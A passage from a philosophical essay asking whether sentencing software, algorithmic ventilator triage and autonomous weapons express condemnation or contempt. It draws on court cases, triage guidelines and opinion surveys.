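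Ryu and Sewell give Ryberg some support, since they think a judge's private state of mind is irrelevant to the message a sentence sends. Just as an act can express contempt that nobody intends, the six-year sentence Joe imposes could express as much condemnation as Judy's because people understand sentences as condemnation. However, they may do so only because they assume somebody has weighed the crime. If Joe encouraged this assumption while following the program every time, he would be a little like the state that pretends to imprison a rapist.

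A comparison with school exams suggests that a court can condemn an offender with a sentence that an algorithm calculated, provided that people acting for the public decided how much each feature of a crime should count. When a machine scans a multiple-choice paper and awards it 80 per cent, the mark still expresses the examiners' assessment, because they set the questions and decided how much each was worth. If the machine had devised a marking scheme that nobody could explain, its marks might be just as accurate, but they wouldn't express any examiner's opinion of the work. Likewise, if nobody acting for the public decided how much each feature of a crime should count, the court can still condemn the crime but can't use the sentence to express how wrong it was.

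### A missing message

Sparrow's main charge against autonomous weapons is that using them expresses contempt for the people they kill. Taylor's complaint about Joe is that the court fails to express something it should. The offender isn't the only person who could object to this failure. The shopkeeper has perhaps the clearest claim, because a community that never condemned robberies like the one she suffered would seem to accept them. Other citizens also have an interest, since the law acts in their name.

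Some philosophers, including Antony Duff, see punishment as part of a conversation in which the state calls a wrongdoer to account and hopes that she will recognise what she did. The robber may be glad to avoid condemnation, but she can't take much part in that conversation if nobody can explain why she got six years. Taylor mentions this concern but doesn't develop it.

Missing condemnation is easier to make up for than an insult. A court could keep its sentencing program and have a judge explain in public how serious each crime was, but an army that treated its enemies as vermin couldn't undo the insult by adding a respectful announcement. Missing condemnation also isn't contemptuous in itself, any more than a stranger's failure to greet us is. It would become contemptuous if, for example, a state had judges sentence people who burgled the rich but left burglaries in poor districts to software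 that nobody understood. Victims in those districts could fairly conclude that the state cared less about what happened to them.

### Death sentences

If condemnation is all that matters, it makes little difference whether the sentence is death. Execution expresses a legal system's strongest condemnation, but both an execution and a six-year sentence for robbery should come from someone with the standing to condemn. A legislature could apparently satisfy Taylor's principle by specifying exactly which murders call for death and having a program apply the rule.

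Many people would still object, probably because of what the state owes the offender before it kills him. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder, partly because it kept courts from considering each offender individually. Elected legislators had passed that law, so it was clear who was condemning the murderers.

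The charge of contempt is also more plausible here than on the hilltop. The gunner is shelling a town, and people may die if stopping him takes longer, whereas the murderer is in a cell and the court has plenty of time. A state that won't have people spend a few days deciding whether to kill him has little excuse. Its excuse would be better if juries had been sentencing Black defendants to death for crimes that sent white defendants to prison, and the program ended this. But the state could get much of that benefit by using the program only to rule out executions and letting people decide on any that remained.

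### How courts use algorithms now

Taylor thinks that few if any real judges behave like Joe. *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (Dancy, 2026) reports that algorithms which predict reoffending inform decisions about sentencing, prison security and parole across the world. *Beyond "Fairness"* (Sabera, 2025) describes COMPAS as a guide to bail and sentencing in many American courts. COMPAS uses a 137-item questionnaire, according to the Australian Academy of Law's *Commentary on John Tasioulas* (2024), and rates the defendant's risk on a ten-point scale. By 2024, Malaysia had gone further and introduced systems designed to determine sentences in cases including rape and drug possession, and China's State Council had announced plans for "intelligent courts".

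Taylor notes a gap in research on how criminal courts use risk scores, so it is hard to know how close judges come to following them automatically. But a score can distort a court's message even if the judge still decides the sentence. In 2013, Wisconsin convicted Paul Zilly of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. His lawyer and the prosecutor had agreed on a year in the county jail. The judge then saw an algorithm's forecast that Zilly was likely to reoffend, and gave him two years in state prison instead. If the length of a sentence expresses how wrong the crime was, the new sentence condemned the theft twice as strongly, although the judge had learned nothing new about it.

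Meaningful public control wouldn't prevent this. Even if a public agency designed the risk score and every judge understood it, the score would still concern what Zilly might do, while condemnation concerns what he has done. According to Dancy, parental neglect and experiences of domestic violence can raise a person's score, but a court can't sensibly say that a theft was worse because the thief's parents neglected him.

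Sabera argues that courts shouldn't base punishment on such predictions at all, because people have a right not to be punished for anything beyond their own actions. A more modest reform would have judges state how much of a sentence is for the crime and how much is to protect the public. The judge could still have given Zilly the second year, but it would have been clear that the year was meant to protect the public rather than to punish him for stealing the lawnmower.

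## Does triage by algorithm tell patients that their lives matter less?

Patients who need a ventilator have committed no crime, so a hospital that ranks them with a program has no one to condemn. It might still wrong the patient who goes without in either of two ways, and it could do one without the other. It might rank her by a rule under which her life counts for less than another patient's. Or, by leaving the ranking to a program, it might treat her as someone whose case no person needed to consider.

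### How a score ranks patients

Triage means deciding who gets treatment first, or at all, when there isn't enough for everyone. Suppose Ruth, Daniel and Mina will each die without a ventilator, and the hospital has only one. Ruth is 76 and was healthy until last week. Daniel is 45 and has used a wheelchair since a car accident. Mina is also 45 and has no disability, but her infection is the worst of the three.

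A scoring rule turns facts about each patient into a score, and the patient with the best score gets the ventilator. The simplest rule uses only the chance of survival. Another multiplies that chance by the number of years the patient would go on to live. A third also multiplies by a weight for the patient's health, which gives a total in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year with an illness or disability as a fraction of one.

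| Patient | Chance of survival | Years of life if saved | Quality weight | Expected years | Expected QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 70% | 10 | 0.9 | 7 | 6.3 |
| Daniel | 60% | 30 | 0.6 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Mina | 50% | 30 | 0.9 | 15 | 13.5 |

Ruth gets the ventilator if the hospital goes by chance of survival, Daniel if it goes by expected years of life, and Mina if it goes by QALYs. The medical facts are the same in each case, so whoever chooses the rule in effect chooses who survives.

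Many real triage scores add up points. *Frailty Triage* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a draft British guideline from March 2020 that gave patients up to 6 points for age and up to 9 for frailty, added more for other illnesses, and subtracted one for women. Nobody with more than 8 points would have gone on a ventilator. A 72-year-old man with a frailty score of 5 would have had 9 points. Health officials reportedly rejected the draft, but any doctor could have added up the points by hand, and the man would have been denied a ventilator just as if a computer had done it.

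The message of a criterion is what a ranking rule expresses about the patients it ranks lower. The message of a decider is what a hospital expresses by having a machine apply the rule. If counting each year of Daniel's life as 0.6 is insulting, it is equally insulting whether a program or a doctor does the multiplication. Even a doctor who is kind to Daniel and hates the rule will rank him exactly as the program would if she follows it. The hospital could therefore end this insult by dropping the weights, even if it kept the program, but not by getting rid of the program alone.

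### Quality-adjusted life years

Disability advocates have long objected to QALYs, mostly in disputes about which treatments insurers and governments should pay for. NCIL, an American disability-rights organisation, complains in a resolution that QALYs value a year of disabled life less than a year of nondisabled life. The National Council on Disability, a federal agency, argues in *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with a Disability* (2019) that medical decision-makers continue to devalue disabled people's lives.

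Part of the complaint is that the weights are wrong. DREDF's *Pharmaceutical Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) points out that the American weights come from surveys in which people underestimate quality of life with a disability, imagining it to be much lower than disabled people typically report. Better surveys could fix this. But even if the weight given to life in a wheelchair were accurate, Daniel could believe that walking again would improve his life without agreeing that the hospital should save Mina instead of him.

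ICER, an American institute that assesses whether drugs are worth their price, replied to the Council that patients deserve to know whether a treatment improves their quality of life, and that discarding measures of it would mean rejecting patients' own experience. ICER also developed a measure, equal value of life years gained, that is meant to stop disability from lowering the value of extra years of life. Daniel would rank above Mina on such a measure.

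The philosophers John, Millum and Wasserman call this difficulty the "QALY trap". Suppose an operation could restore Daniel's ability to walk. If it is worth paying for because it would make each year of his life better, a year in the wheelchair must count for less than a year out of it. But then, if Daniel's and Mina's other prospects are the same, saving his life produces less value than saving hers. It seems we can't both value lives equally when we save them and value improvements in their quality. To escape the trap, John and colleagues propose a moderate prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off.

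Anderson and Pildes's test suggests another way out of the trap, because a good reason for one act can be an unacceptable reason for another. Daniel's paralysis is a good reason to pay for his operation, but someone who valued him as an equal could still refuse to treat it as a reason to let him die. The problem arises only for people who want a single scale for both decisions. Giving up that scale has drawbacks, however. Beckstead and Ord, in *Bubbles under the Wallpaper*, argue that discrimination of this kind is one of four unpalatable consequences that any approach to setting priorities in health care must face, and that critics of QALYs give too little attention to the problems with the alternatives.

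### Alabama's ventilator plan

The same complaint became urgent in the spring of 2020, when American states expected to run out of ventilators. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program*, two disability organisations complained to the federal health department on 24 March about Alabama's emergency plan, which included 2010 criteria for deciding who should get a ventilator in a disaster.

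*Discrimination and Bias in State Triage Protocols Toward Populations With Intellectual Disabilities* quotes a warning in an appendix to the criteria that people with "severe mental retardation" or advanced dementia might be poor candidates for ventilators. According to the next sentence of the appendix, people with intellectual disabilities now lived into their sixties on average, and people with significant neurological impairments could "enjoy productive happy lives". This undermined the most obvious medical reasons for turning these patients away. If they could survive treatment and live for decades, it is hard to see what reason remained except the disability itself.

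The department's civil rights office settled the matter within about two weeks. HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) reports that the state had already issued new guidelines in February, but the old criteria remained on some of its websites, and it wasn't clear whether hospitals could still apply them. Alabama agreed to take the old criteria down, to say publicly that they weren't in effect, and not to single out disabilities or use strict age cut-offs in future. The office closed the case without finding the state liable. Its director, Roger Severino, said that people with disabilities "have equal worth and dignity" and shouldn't get lower priority because of a supposedly lower quality of life.

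The advocates had a practical worry as well as an expressive objection, since a doctor might have found the old document and followed it. But perhaps no patient ever lost a ventilator under the criteria. In May 2020, Bagenstos wrote in *Who Gets the Ventilator?* that American health systems seemed to have come through the first wave without openly rationing care. The case shows that a criterion can be insulting before anyone applies it, even when no machine is involved.

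*Against Personal Ventilator Reallocation*, an article on taking ventilators from patients who rely on them, puts the complaint most directly in expressive terms. It argues that for many disabled people ventilators came to symbolise whether society thought them "worth saving", and recalls the Nazi programme that killed disabled people as having "lives unworthy of life". Alabama's officials presumably didn't intend that message, but an act can be insulting without intent, as when the hotel guest took a Black man for the valet. *Disability, Offense, and the Expressivist Objection to Medical Aid in Dying*, which defends similar objections to assisted dying, admits that what an act expresses is often unclear, though the Alabama appendix was clearer than most because it named the groups.

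### The defenders' answer

Few people defended Alabama's wording. The legal scholar Govind Persad, who supports rationing by medical evidence, also rejects judgments about quality of life. He and Bagenstos disagree about whether hospitals may favour patients with a better chance of surviving. Bagenstos, who represented complainants in several states, thinks a disability should count only if it prevents the treatment from working or will kill the patient very soon anyway. Persad argues in *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic* (2020) that saving more lives requires only recognising that each life has equal value.

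Persad imagines twenty patients with a 50 per cent chance of survival, twenty with a 10 per cent chance, and twenty treatments. Treating the first group saves ten people on average. A lottery would give about ten treatments to each group and save six. Persad points out that his policy of treating the first group would save more disabled people than the lottery even if everyone in the second group were disabled and only five people in the first group were. The difference is small, at 2.5 against 2.25 on average, and the lottery would save more disabled people if only three in the first group were disabled. But the example shows that a criterion can help disabled patients overall even if it disadvantages some of them.

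Losing on this criterion doesn't seem insulting in itself. If a lifeguard can reach only one of two drowning swimmers and goes to the nearer one, the other swimmer's family has no reason to believe the lifeguard thought his life mattered less. They might see it differently if the town had always made people like him swim further out. Hellman and the civil rights lawyer Kate Nicholson make a similar point about disability. A University of Virginia School of Law article quotes them: "Treating all lives equally doesn't work if some start out with a significant disadvantage." They propose reserving part of the supply for patients whom the usual criteria would disadvantage. Wasserman's *How to Compromise on Saving the Most Lives* (2021) endorses this as a principled compromise between saving the most lives and showing everyone equal concern and respect. Persad and Hellman both appeal to equality,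 but disagree about whether triage should make up for earlier unfairness.

A survival score can also go wrong by measuring how much help patients need instead of how likely they are to survive. In March 2020, NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines in England, recommended using a frailty scale to help decide who should be considered for intensive care. People who need help with daily activities score higher on the scale, but Wilkinson points out that someone with a stable muscle condition could need a lot of help without being more likely to die of pneumonia. After protests and a threatened court case, NICE limited the scale to patients over 65 and called for individual assessments of younger people. Wilkinson defends frailty scores as measures of physical vulnerability, not of disability as such, but he accepts that this defence is weaker if the real reason for using them is quality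 of life. He also criticises guidelines that refer vaguely to patients who would "benefit", because officials could cite survival in public while acting on a less popular reason.

### A law about criteria and deciders

Germany tried to regulate both the criterion for triage and who applies it. After disabled complainants won a case in the Constitutional Court in 2021, parliament passed a law on triage during shortages caused by infectious disease. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival and had to ignore disability, age and frailty as such. Two doctors with experience of intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree.

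The court struck the law down in an order published on 4 November 2025. It found that the law interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their occupation, and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The medical association of Bremen, where two of the suing doctors work, welcomed the ruling in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (Ärztekammer Bremen, 2025). The German Disability Council called the ruling "a fatal signal" in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (Deutscher Behindertenrat, 2025).

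The Council's explanation of the "signal" was mostly about protection, although the complaint sounds expressive. It feared that disabled people would be defenceless in a crisis and that their treatment would depend on which state they lived in. The court had said nothing about the value of their lives, and its earlier ruling still obliges lawmakers to protect them.

The requirement for two doctors is harder to classify. One doctor might catch the other's mistakes or prejudices, but a well-tested program might too. If the requirement is worth keeping even when a program would reach the same results, patients must have some claim to a person's attention apart from better results.

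### Does someone have to look at the patient?

A patient who complains that nobody looked at her may mean that the hospital missed something. The American health department insists on individual assessments for this reason, since people with the same diagnosis can differ too much for one rule to turn them all away. But a program can assess patients individually too. One that uses Daniel's lung function and blood tests draws on more information about him than a doctor who sees a wheelchair and ticks a box. In a matched case, the program has all the information the doctor has, so the only remaining complaint is that no person weighed it.

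Bagenstos's argument casts doubt on the complaint that triage without human judgment is insulting in itself. He thinks even a lottery would be fairer than putting disabled people at the back of the queue. If the complaint were right, a lottery would be as insulting as a program, since nobody weighs a patient's case in a lottery either. Yet the losers have no obvious reason to feel slighted.

A critic could reply that the lottery doesn't assess anyone. A school that fills its places by drawing names insults no applicant, but it might insult them if it had a computer judge their personal essays, because they offered something of themselves and nobody read it. Whether triage resembles judging the essays depends on the criterion. Estimating that Mina has a 50 per cent chance of survival doesn't involve judging her as a person. Deciding that Daniel's remaining years are worth 0.6 each comes much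 closer to judging him. It seems worse for a hospital to decide this without anyone thinking about him, though a doctor who thought about him for an hour and then applied the same weight would still have insulted him.

The robber had a stronger claim to attention than Mina, because her sentence was supposed to be a response to what she had done, and Mina's place in the queue is not. Susienka would still say that Mina deserves recognition respect, and that somebody must therefore bear the moral weight of letting her die. That would also apply to a doctor who used a lottery, unless taking responsibility for choosing the lottery is enough. If it is, it is hard to see why taking responsibility for choosing a carefully tested program wouldn't be.

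Basing this claim on respect for moral agents raises a further difficulty. The people whom Alabama's criteria singled out included some with profound intellectual disabilities, who may not be moral agents in the usual sense. It would be perverse if they had less claim to a human decision than other patients. *Dignity as recognition respect* (2026), which discusses three young children at the centre of British court cases about life support, explores a broader view on which recognition respect isn't only for persons in Kant's sense. That view helps to include these patients, but it doesn't show that respecting them requires a human to rank them.

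Appeals to dignity in this area are often too vague to settle such questions. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act mentions dignity six times without defining it, and argues that using the word uncritically can be counterproductive. *Beyond generic principles* (Primc, 2026) finds that the ethics of AI in organ transplantation still lacks systematic analysis. Other recent work on transplants raises more specific concerns, but these are mostly about bias, trust and the effects on patients.

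### Impersonality as equal regard

In triage, we may show patients respect by ignoring certain facts about them, even though we often show respect in ordinary life by paying attention to someone. Suppose the doctor on duty recognises Ruth as the teacher who taught him to read. If he gives her the ventilator for that reason, he pays her personal attention but treats Daniel and Mina as less important. Persad recommends that the people who allocate ventilators not see a patient's name, gender, race or nationality, or any disability that doesn't affect the treatment. They then wouldn't know that Daniel uses a wheelchair or that Ruth taught the doctor.

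Disabled patients have particular reasons to want this. *Disability Bias in Patient Prioritization* (2026) cites studies that found biased views of disabled people to be common among physicians. *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity* (2023) found that some American states' plans used subjective descriptions, such as dementia with "loss of ability to smile", and warned that vague instructions invite prejudice. If a hospital replaces such judgments with a program because it wants Daniel's chances to count as much as anyone else's, that choice expresses regard for him, even though no one looks at him when the program ranks him.

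A program can exclude personal judgments, but it can also hide them. *AI‐Assisted Decision‐Making for End‐Stage Organ Failure* (2025) explains that if doctors have rarely given a treatment to some group, an AI system may wrongly predict that the group wouldn't benefit from it. The system's advice then leads to fewer treatments for the group, which produces more misleading data. In that case the program passes on the prejudice of doctors who saw a patient's wheelchair, even though it never sees the wheelchair itself. The fault is in the criterion, so having a doctor apply the same score wouldn't fix it.

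Impersonality expresses indifference when the hospital ignores things it should care about. Suppose the managers install a program to save staff time and never ask who would notice if a clerk typed Ruth's age as 96. They have neglected her even if the clerk types it correctly, just as a school that never checks its fire exits neglects its pupils even if no fire breaks out. Another hospital could use the same program but test it regularly, let doctors challenge mistakes, and ask someone to explain the result to each family. That hospital would be much harder to accuse of not caring, though its ranking would be just as impersonal.

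The explanation matters partly because patients need more from a hospital than a fair place in the queue. According to *The integration of psychosocial care, ethical governance, and patient-centered research* (2026), transplant patients may lose their sense of agency and connection if they believe algorithms make the decisions. Patients who feel this way may be missing a kind of attention that an allocation program can't give, though the hospital wouldn't necessarily have wronged them.

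Primc's account of transplantation suggests where to find it. She distinguishes the ethics of putting a patient on the waiting list, which centres on that patient, from the ethics of allocating organs, which is about fairness among everyone waiting. The doctor treating Daniel should be on his side. She should know what he is afraid of, correct the record if it makes him look sicker than he is, and stay with him if he doesn't get the ventilator. Whoever allocates the ventilator should be impartial. A doctor who does both jobs may have to give up on one of her own patients to save another. Giving the allocation to a program could free her to care for all three, but a hospital that used the program as an excuse to send her home would insult them after all.

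## What do people take machine decisions to say about them?

When a hospital uses a program as an excuse to send the doctor home, the insult to patients comes from the hospital's reasons. Some critics object to machine deciders whatever the reasons for using them, and their objection depends on the practice having an insulting public meaning. Sparrow claims that the use of killer robots already has such a meaning, because he thinks most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses profound disrespect. Researchers can check whether most people do feel this way.

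Surveys are weaker evidence if Anderson and Pildes are right that a whole society can misread its own practices. But even they think people must be able to recognise what a practice means. If hardly anyone saw an insult in sentencing software after thinking carefully about it, it would be hard to maintain that there was one.

Sparrow's evidence is public hostility to the weapons, but people can be hostile to them for many reasons. Someone who doesn't believe that autonomous weapons express contempt might still oppose them because they could hit the wrong people, or because nobody could stop them once they were in the air.

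### Polls about killer robots

In 2013, after campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons had appealed to the public conscience, the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about the weapons. She recalls in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), on the blog Duck of Minerva, that most respondents opposed them, including most of the military personnel in her sample. A reply on the same blog, *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), objected that such questions mix up people's views on autonomy with their views on weapons. A pacifist, for example, would oppose an autonomous weapon because she opposes all weapons.

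Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports a much larger poll from late 2018, in which 61 per cent of 18,795 adults opposed the use of these weapons in war, 22 per cent supported it and the rest weren't sure. The pollsters told respondents that the weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike drones whose targets people choose.

Ipsos also asked the opponents for their reasons. Two-thirds agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", 54 per cent thought the weapons would be unaccountable, and 45 per cent worried about technical failures. These figures add up to well over 100 per cent, so many opponents must have had more than one concern, and the poll can't show which mattered most.

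The answer about a moral line is the poll's best evidence for Sparrow, because it seems to express an objection that better technology wouldn't remove. But people can think something crosses a moral line without thinking it insults anyone, as many do about marriage between cousins. An opponent who chose that answer might have believed that only beings with a conscience may kill, which is the objection that machines can't act for moral reasons. None of the poll's answers mentioned disrespect for the people killed.

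A more recent survey separates moral opposition from other attitudes, though it has no question about disrespect either. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Participants in every country rated the autonomous system least appropriate, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

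Participants also rated their agreement with three statements of principle, such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Those who agreed more strongly were less willing to accept the autonomous system. However, the belief that AI benefits society predicted people's answers about four times as well. This suggests that many people judge a weapon partly by what they think of AI in general, including the AI they use at home or at work.

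Another result counts against the idea that opponents are simply afraid of AI. After Jungherr and colleagues controlled for people's other attitudes, those who saw greater dangers in AI, including a loss of control over people's lives, were slightly more willing to accept the autonomous system. They may think their country needs something so powerful. People could still have a narrower fear that a particular weapon will kill the wrong people, and experiments have found good evidence that they do.

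### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka 2023) reports a June 2022 experiment in which 999 Americans read a story about a United Nations force fighting the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force's commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village. He can send a drone whose human pilot chooses what to hit, or one whose program chooses. Participants said which drone they would prefer him to use, and different groups received different information about each drone's risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

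Only 7 per cent of people who received no information about risk preferred the autonomous drone. Telling people that the two drones were equally risky doubled the odds that they would choose it, and telling them that the piloted drone was slightly riskier raised the odds a further tenfold. Starting from 7 per cent, these ratios imply that roughly 13 per cent chose the autonomous drone when the risks were equal and about 60 per cent when it was slightly safer. Making it much safer did not significantly increase that share, so a large minority still wanted a human pilot even when the piloted drone was considerably less accurate.

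The group who heard that the risks were equal came closest to a matched case, and nearly all of them preferred the pilot. This result fits the expressive objection, but it doesn't show how much people care which drone the commander sends, because even a slight preference for the pilot would produce it. Many participants switched to the autonomous drone when it was slightly more accurate. They may have seen no insult in using it, or they may have thought the insult less important than the villagers' lives.

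Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka also asked 300 other Americans to estimate the risk of hitting the wrong people themselves. Their average estimates were about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. So if a poll doesn't mention accuracy, most respondents will assume the autonomous weapon is more likely to hit the wrong people. But those who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone, so expected mistakes can't explain the whole preference.

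Worries about accountability seem to explain less of it. In the main experiment, telling participants that officers would answer for unlawful deaths didn't make them significantly more willing to use the autonomous drone. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths if a program had chosen the target, but they were no less likely than the other respondents to choose the autonomous drone.

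Attitudes also depend on what other countries are doing. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in the spring of 2025. Support for building AI-enabled weapons, which needn't be autonomous, rose to 53 per cent if another country was developing them. Strong support roughly doubled, from 12 to 25 per cent. A rival's weapons programme can't make a weapon more respectful to the people it kills, so respondents probably felt a greater need for it. If so, support for a weapon can rise a long way while its public meaning stays the same.

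### Is death by robot undignified?

The survey asked 1,037 Americans to compare the two drones in several respects, including human dignity. On dignity, 71 per cent saw no difference, yet 41 per cent said that being killed by a computer program was less ethical than being killed by a human pilot. This is the best available evidence against Sparrow's inference. It suggests that many people think killing by a machine is morally worse but don't think it takes away the victim's dignity.

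The question is an imperfect test of his view. "Dignity" is an abstract word, and people who said there was no difference might have thought that both drones treat their victims like vermin. Many people already dislike killing by remote control, so a comparison with a soldier on the ground might have produced a different result. According to the blog reply to Carpenter, moral attitudes are often unconscious and hard to put into words, so some of the 41 per cent may have sensed an insult but wouldn't have called it a violation of dignity.

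When asked to explain their choice in the main experiment, most participants who preferred the piloted drone and had received no information about risk said that a person would be better at telling civilians from insurgents. Others objected on principle. One wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", and another that "Humans have compassion, computers don't". These participants thought the machine's decision lacked something. Nobody clearly said that the commander would show contempt for the insurgents by sending a machine.

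Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found that people who care more about dignity are less likely to prefer the autonomous drone. A month after the experiment, they asked 836 of the participants whether even terrorists should be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether execution by a machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. They averaged the answers into a single score. But anyone who thinks that only humans should kill humans will reject a robot that kills humans, whatever they think about dignity. The link between the score and people's preferences may therefore be poor evidence of perceived disrespect. The link also weakened when the autonomous drone was safer.

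### Refusing someone a ventilator

Participants in the drone experiments judged what happened to somebody else, but Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, asked people to imagine being the patient. They recruited North Americans online and analysed 1,191 responses from 478 of them. In each story, the patient needed a kidney, a ventilator or a diagnosis. Either a healthcare professional or an "AI healthcare app" made the decision, using the same information, and the patient either got what she needed or didn't.

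Participants answered one set of questions about whether the decider had treated the patient with dignity and respect, and another about whether it had dehumanised her, for example by treating her as if she were an object. The table gives the average scores, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Dignity and respect: human | Dignity and respect: AI | Dehumanisation: human | Dehumanisation: AI |
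|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney or ventilator given | 3.55 | 3.37 | 2.62 | 3.31 |
| Kidney or ventilator refused | 3.06 | 2.80 | 3.01 | 3.52 |
| Diagnosis made | 3.69 | 3.39 | 2.50 | 3.17 |
| No diagnosis made | 3.55 | 3.14 | 2.78 | 3.26 |

People found the AI more dehumanising than a human in every case. When it refused them a kidney or ventilator, the difference was moderate, at about half a standard deviation. They felt more dehumanised when the AI gave them the ventilator than when a human refused it. But for dignity and respect, the difference between human and AI was statistically significant only for diagnosis. For refused kidneys and ventilators it was 0.26 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. A larger study might confirm a difference of that size, but it would still be small.

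It isn't obvious how someone could feel more dehumanised without feeling treated with less dignity. One explanation is that participants took the question about objects literally. A patient having a brain scan could truthfully say that the scanner treats her as an object without feeling insulted. Another is that asking whether an app had treated them with dignity made no more sense to them than asking the same about the wind that scattered the beer bottles. One participant wrote that the app "can't really treat any [one] with or without dignity and respect".

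The scores for dignity also depended heavily on whether participants got the ventilator. When the decider was human, people who were refused it gave scores half a point lower than people who received it. One person refused by a human complained, "I was treated as a number in an equation". Another thought the decision was fair because it used criteria that applied to every patient. Since the procedure was the same whether or not people got the ventilator, the gap suggests that the scores partly reflect disappointment.

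People may also assume that a machine follows a different rule from a human. Formosa and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dietvorst and Bartels, who found that people expect AI systems to maximise overall results by trading some people's interests against others', and object to this even when the overall result is best. They also cite work by Longoni and colleagues in which people doubted that AI could take account of their unique circumstances. A patient who thinks like this might be objecting to the criterion she imagines the program using, and might be just as upset if a doctor used it.

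Formosa and colleagues report a similar pattern in an earlier study of AI in recruitment, training and dismissal, where both the decider and the outcome affected whether people felt they had been treated with dignity. A dismissed employee who felt denied dignity could blame the program, the manager who relied on it or the company that bought it. In the ventilator case, too, there is more than one possible target. The questions about dignity and dehumanisation were about the app, but critics think the hospital, not the app, insults patients by putting an app in charge of them.

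### Differences between countries and over time

Reactions to killer robots differ between countries, which might suggest that the weapons' public meaning differs too. In the 2018 poll, opposition ranged from 37 per cent in India to 78 per cent in Turkey, and the proportion of opponents who said that the weapons crossed a moral line ranged from half in Israel to 85 per cent in France. But Indians might support the weapons because they feel more threatened by their neighbours, and still agree with Turks about what using them expresses.

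Differences within countries may be larger than differences between them. Jungherr and colleagues calculate that only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI lies between the nine countries they surveyed, so a typical German and a typical American are much closer in their support than two Germans picked at random. About half of the variation between countries disappears after allowing for differences in people's attitudes to AI, military force and other matters.

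The effect of accuracy also seems to hold outside the United States. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, compared opinion in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's summary of the experiment, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, though support was highest in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Many people think terrorists deserve less respect than ordinary soldiers, so if people saw the weapon mainly as an insult to those it kills, we might have expected them to object more to its use against soldiers.

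It is hard to tell whether attitudes have changed. Between 2017 and 2018, opposition in the Ipsos polls rose from 56 to 61 per cent. Human Rights Watch (2019) notes that the 2018 poll added Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands, but average opposition in those three countries was also about 61 per cent, so they don't explain the rise. Opponents' reasons hardly changed between the 2018 poll and another Ipsos poll in 2020. In both polls, 66 per cent of opponents said that the weapons would cross a moral line.

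The 2026 survey is weak evidence that people have become more tolerant since 2018, because the two surveys asked different questions. In 2018, 72 per cent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, whereas in 2026 the average German rating of the autonomous defence system wasn't below the middle of the scale. But a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units" sounds less alarming than a lethal weapon that picks its own targets, and the 2026 description doesn't mention killing anyone. Russia's invasion of Ukraine may still have changed some minds, and Germans who trust Russia less are slightly more supportive of military AI.

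Younger people may be more accepting of autonomous weapons. An Ipsos poll of 11,500 adults, *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, found that 29 per cent of those under 35 supported using them, compared with 18 per cent of those aged 50 to 64. In the United States the figures were 41 and 28 per cent. If today's young people keep their views, opposition will gradually decline, but they could become more cautious as they age.

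### What a decisive study would measure

To test Sparrow's claim, researchers could tell some participants that a pilot killed the gunner on the hilltop and others that an autonomous weapon did. Everyone would learn that the pilot and the weapon were equally accurate, that either would have spared him if he had surrendered, and that a named commander was accountable for the attack. The researchers would check that participants believed all this, since people tend to assume that the machine makes more mistakes.

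They would then ask participants whether the army had shown contempt for the gunner. They would ask separately whether the attack was wrong, whether a person ought to have made the decision, and whether the participant would support using the weapon. Participants could then say that a human should have decided without having to say that the army had insulted anyone. The questions should be about the army, because few people think a weapon can hold anyone in contempt.

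Comparison cases would make the answers easier to interpret. Other participants could read that soldiers mutilated the gunner's corpse, or that a cruise missile killed him. If Sparrow is right, people should find the killing by the robot much more contemptuous than the killing by the missile, and perhaps nearly as contemptuous as the mutilation. If they rate the two killings about the same, the shared understanding he describes does not exist, no matter how many of them would vote for a ban.

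The researchers should also vary the army's reason for using the weapon. Some participants would read that the army wanted to protect bystanders, and others that its pilots disliked choosing whom to kill. If people saw contempt only in the second case, Anderson and Pildes's theory about reasons would explain their reactions without assuming that autonomous weapons are insulting in themselves. A critic who wants to condemn every use of these weapons needs people to see contempt in the first case too.

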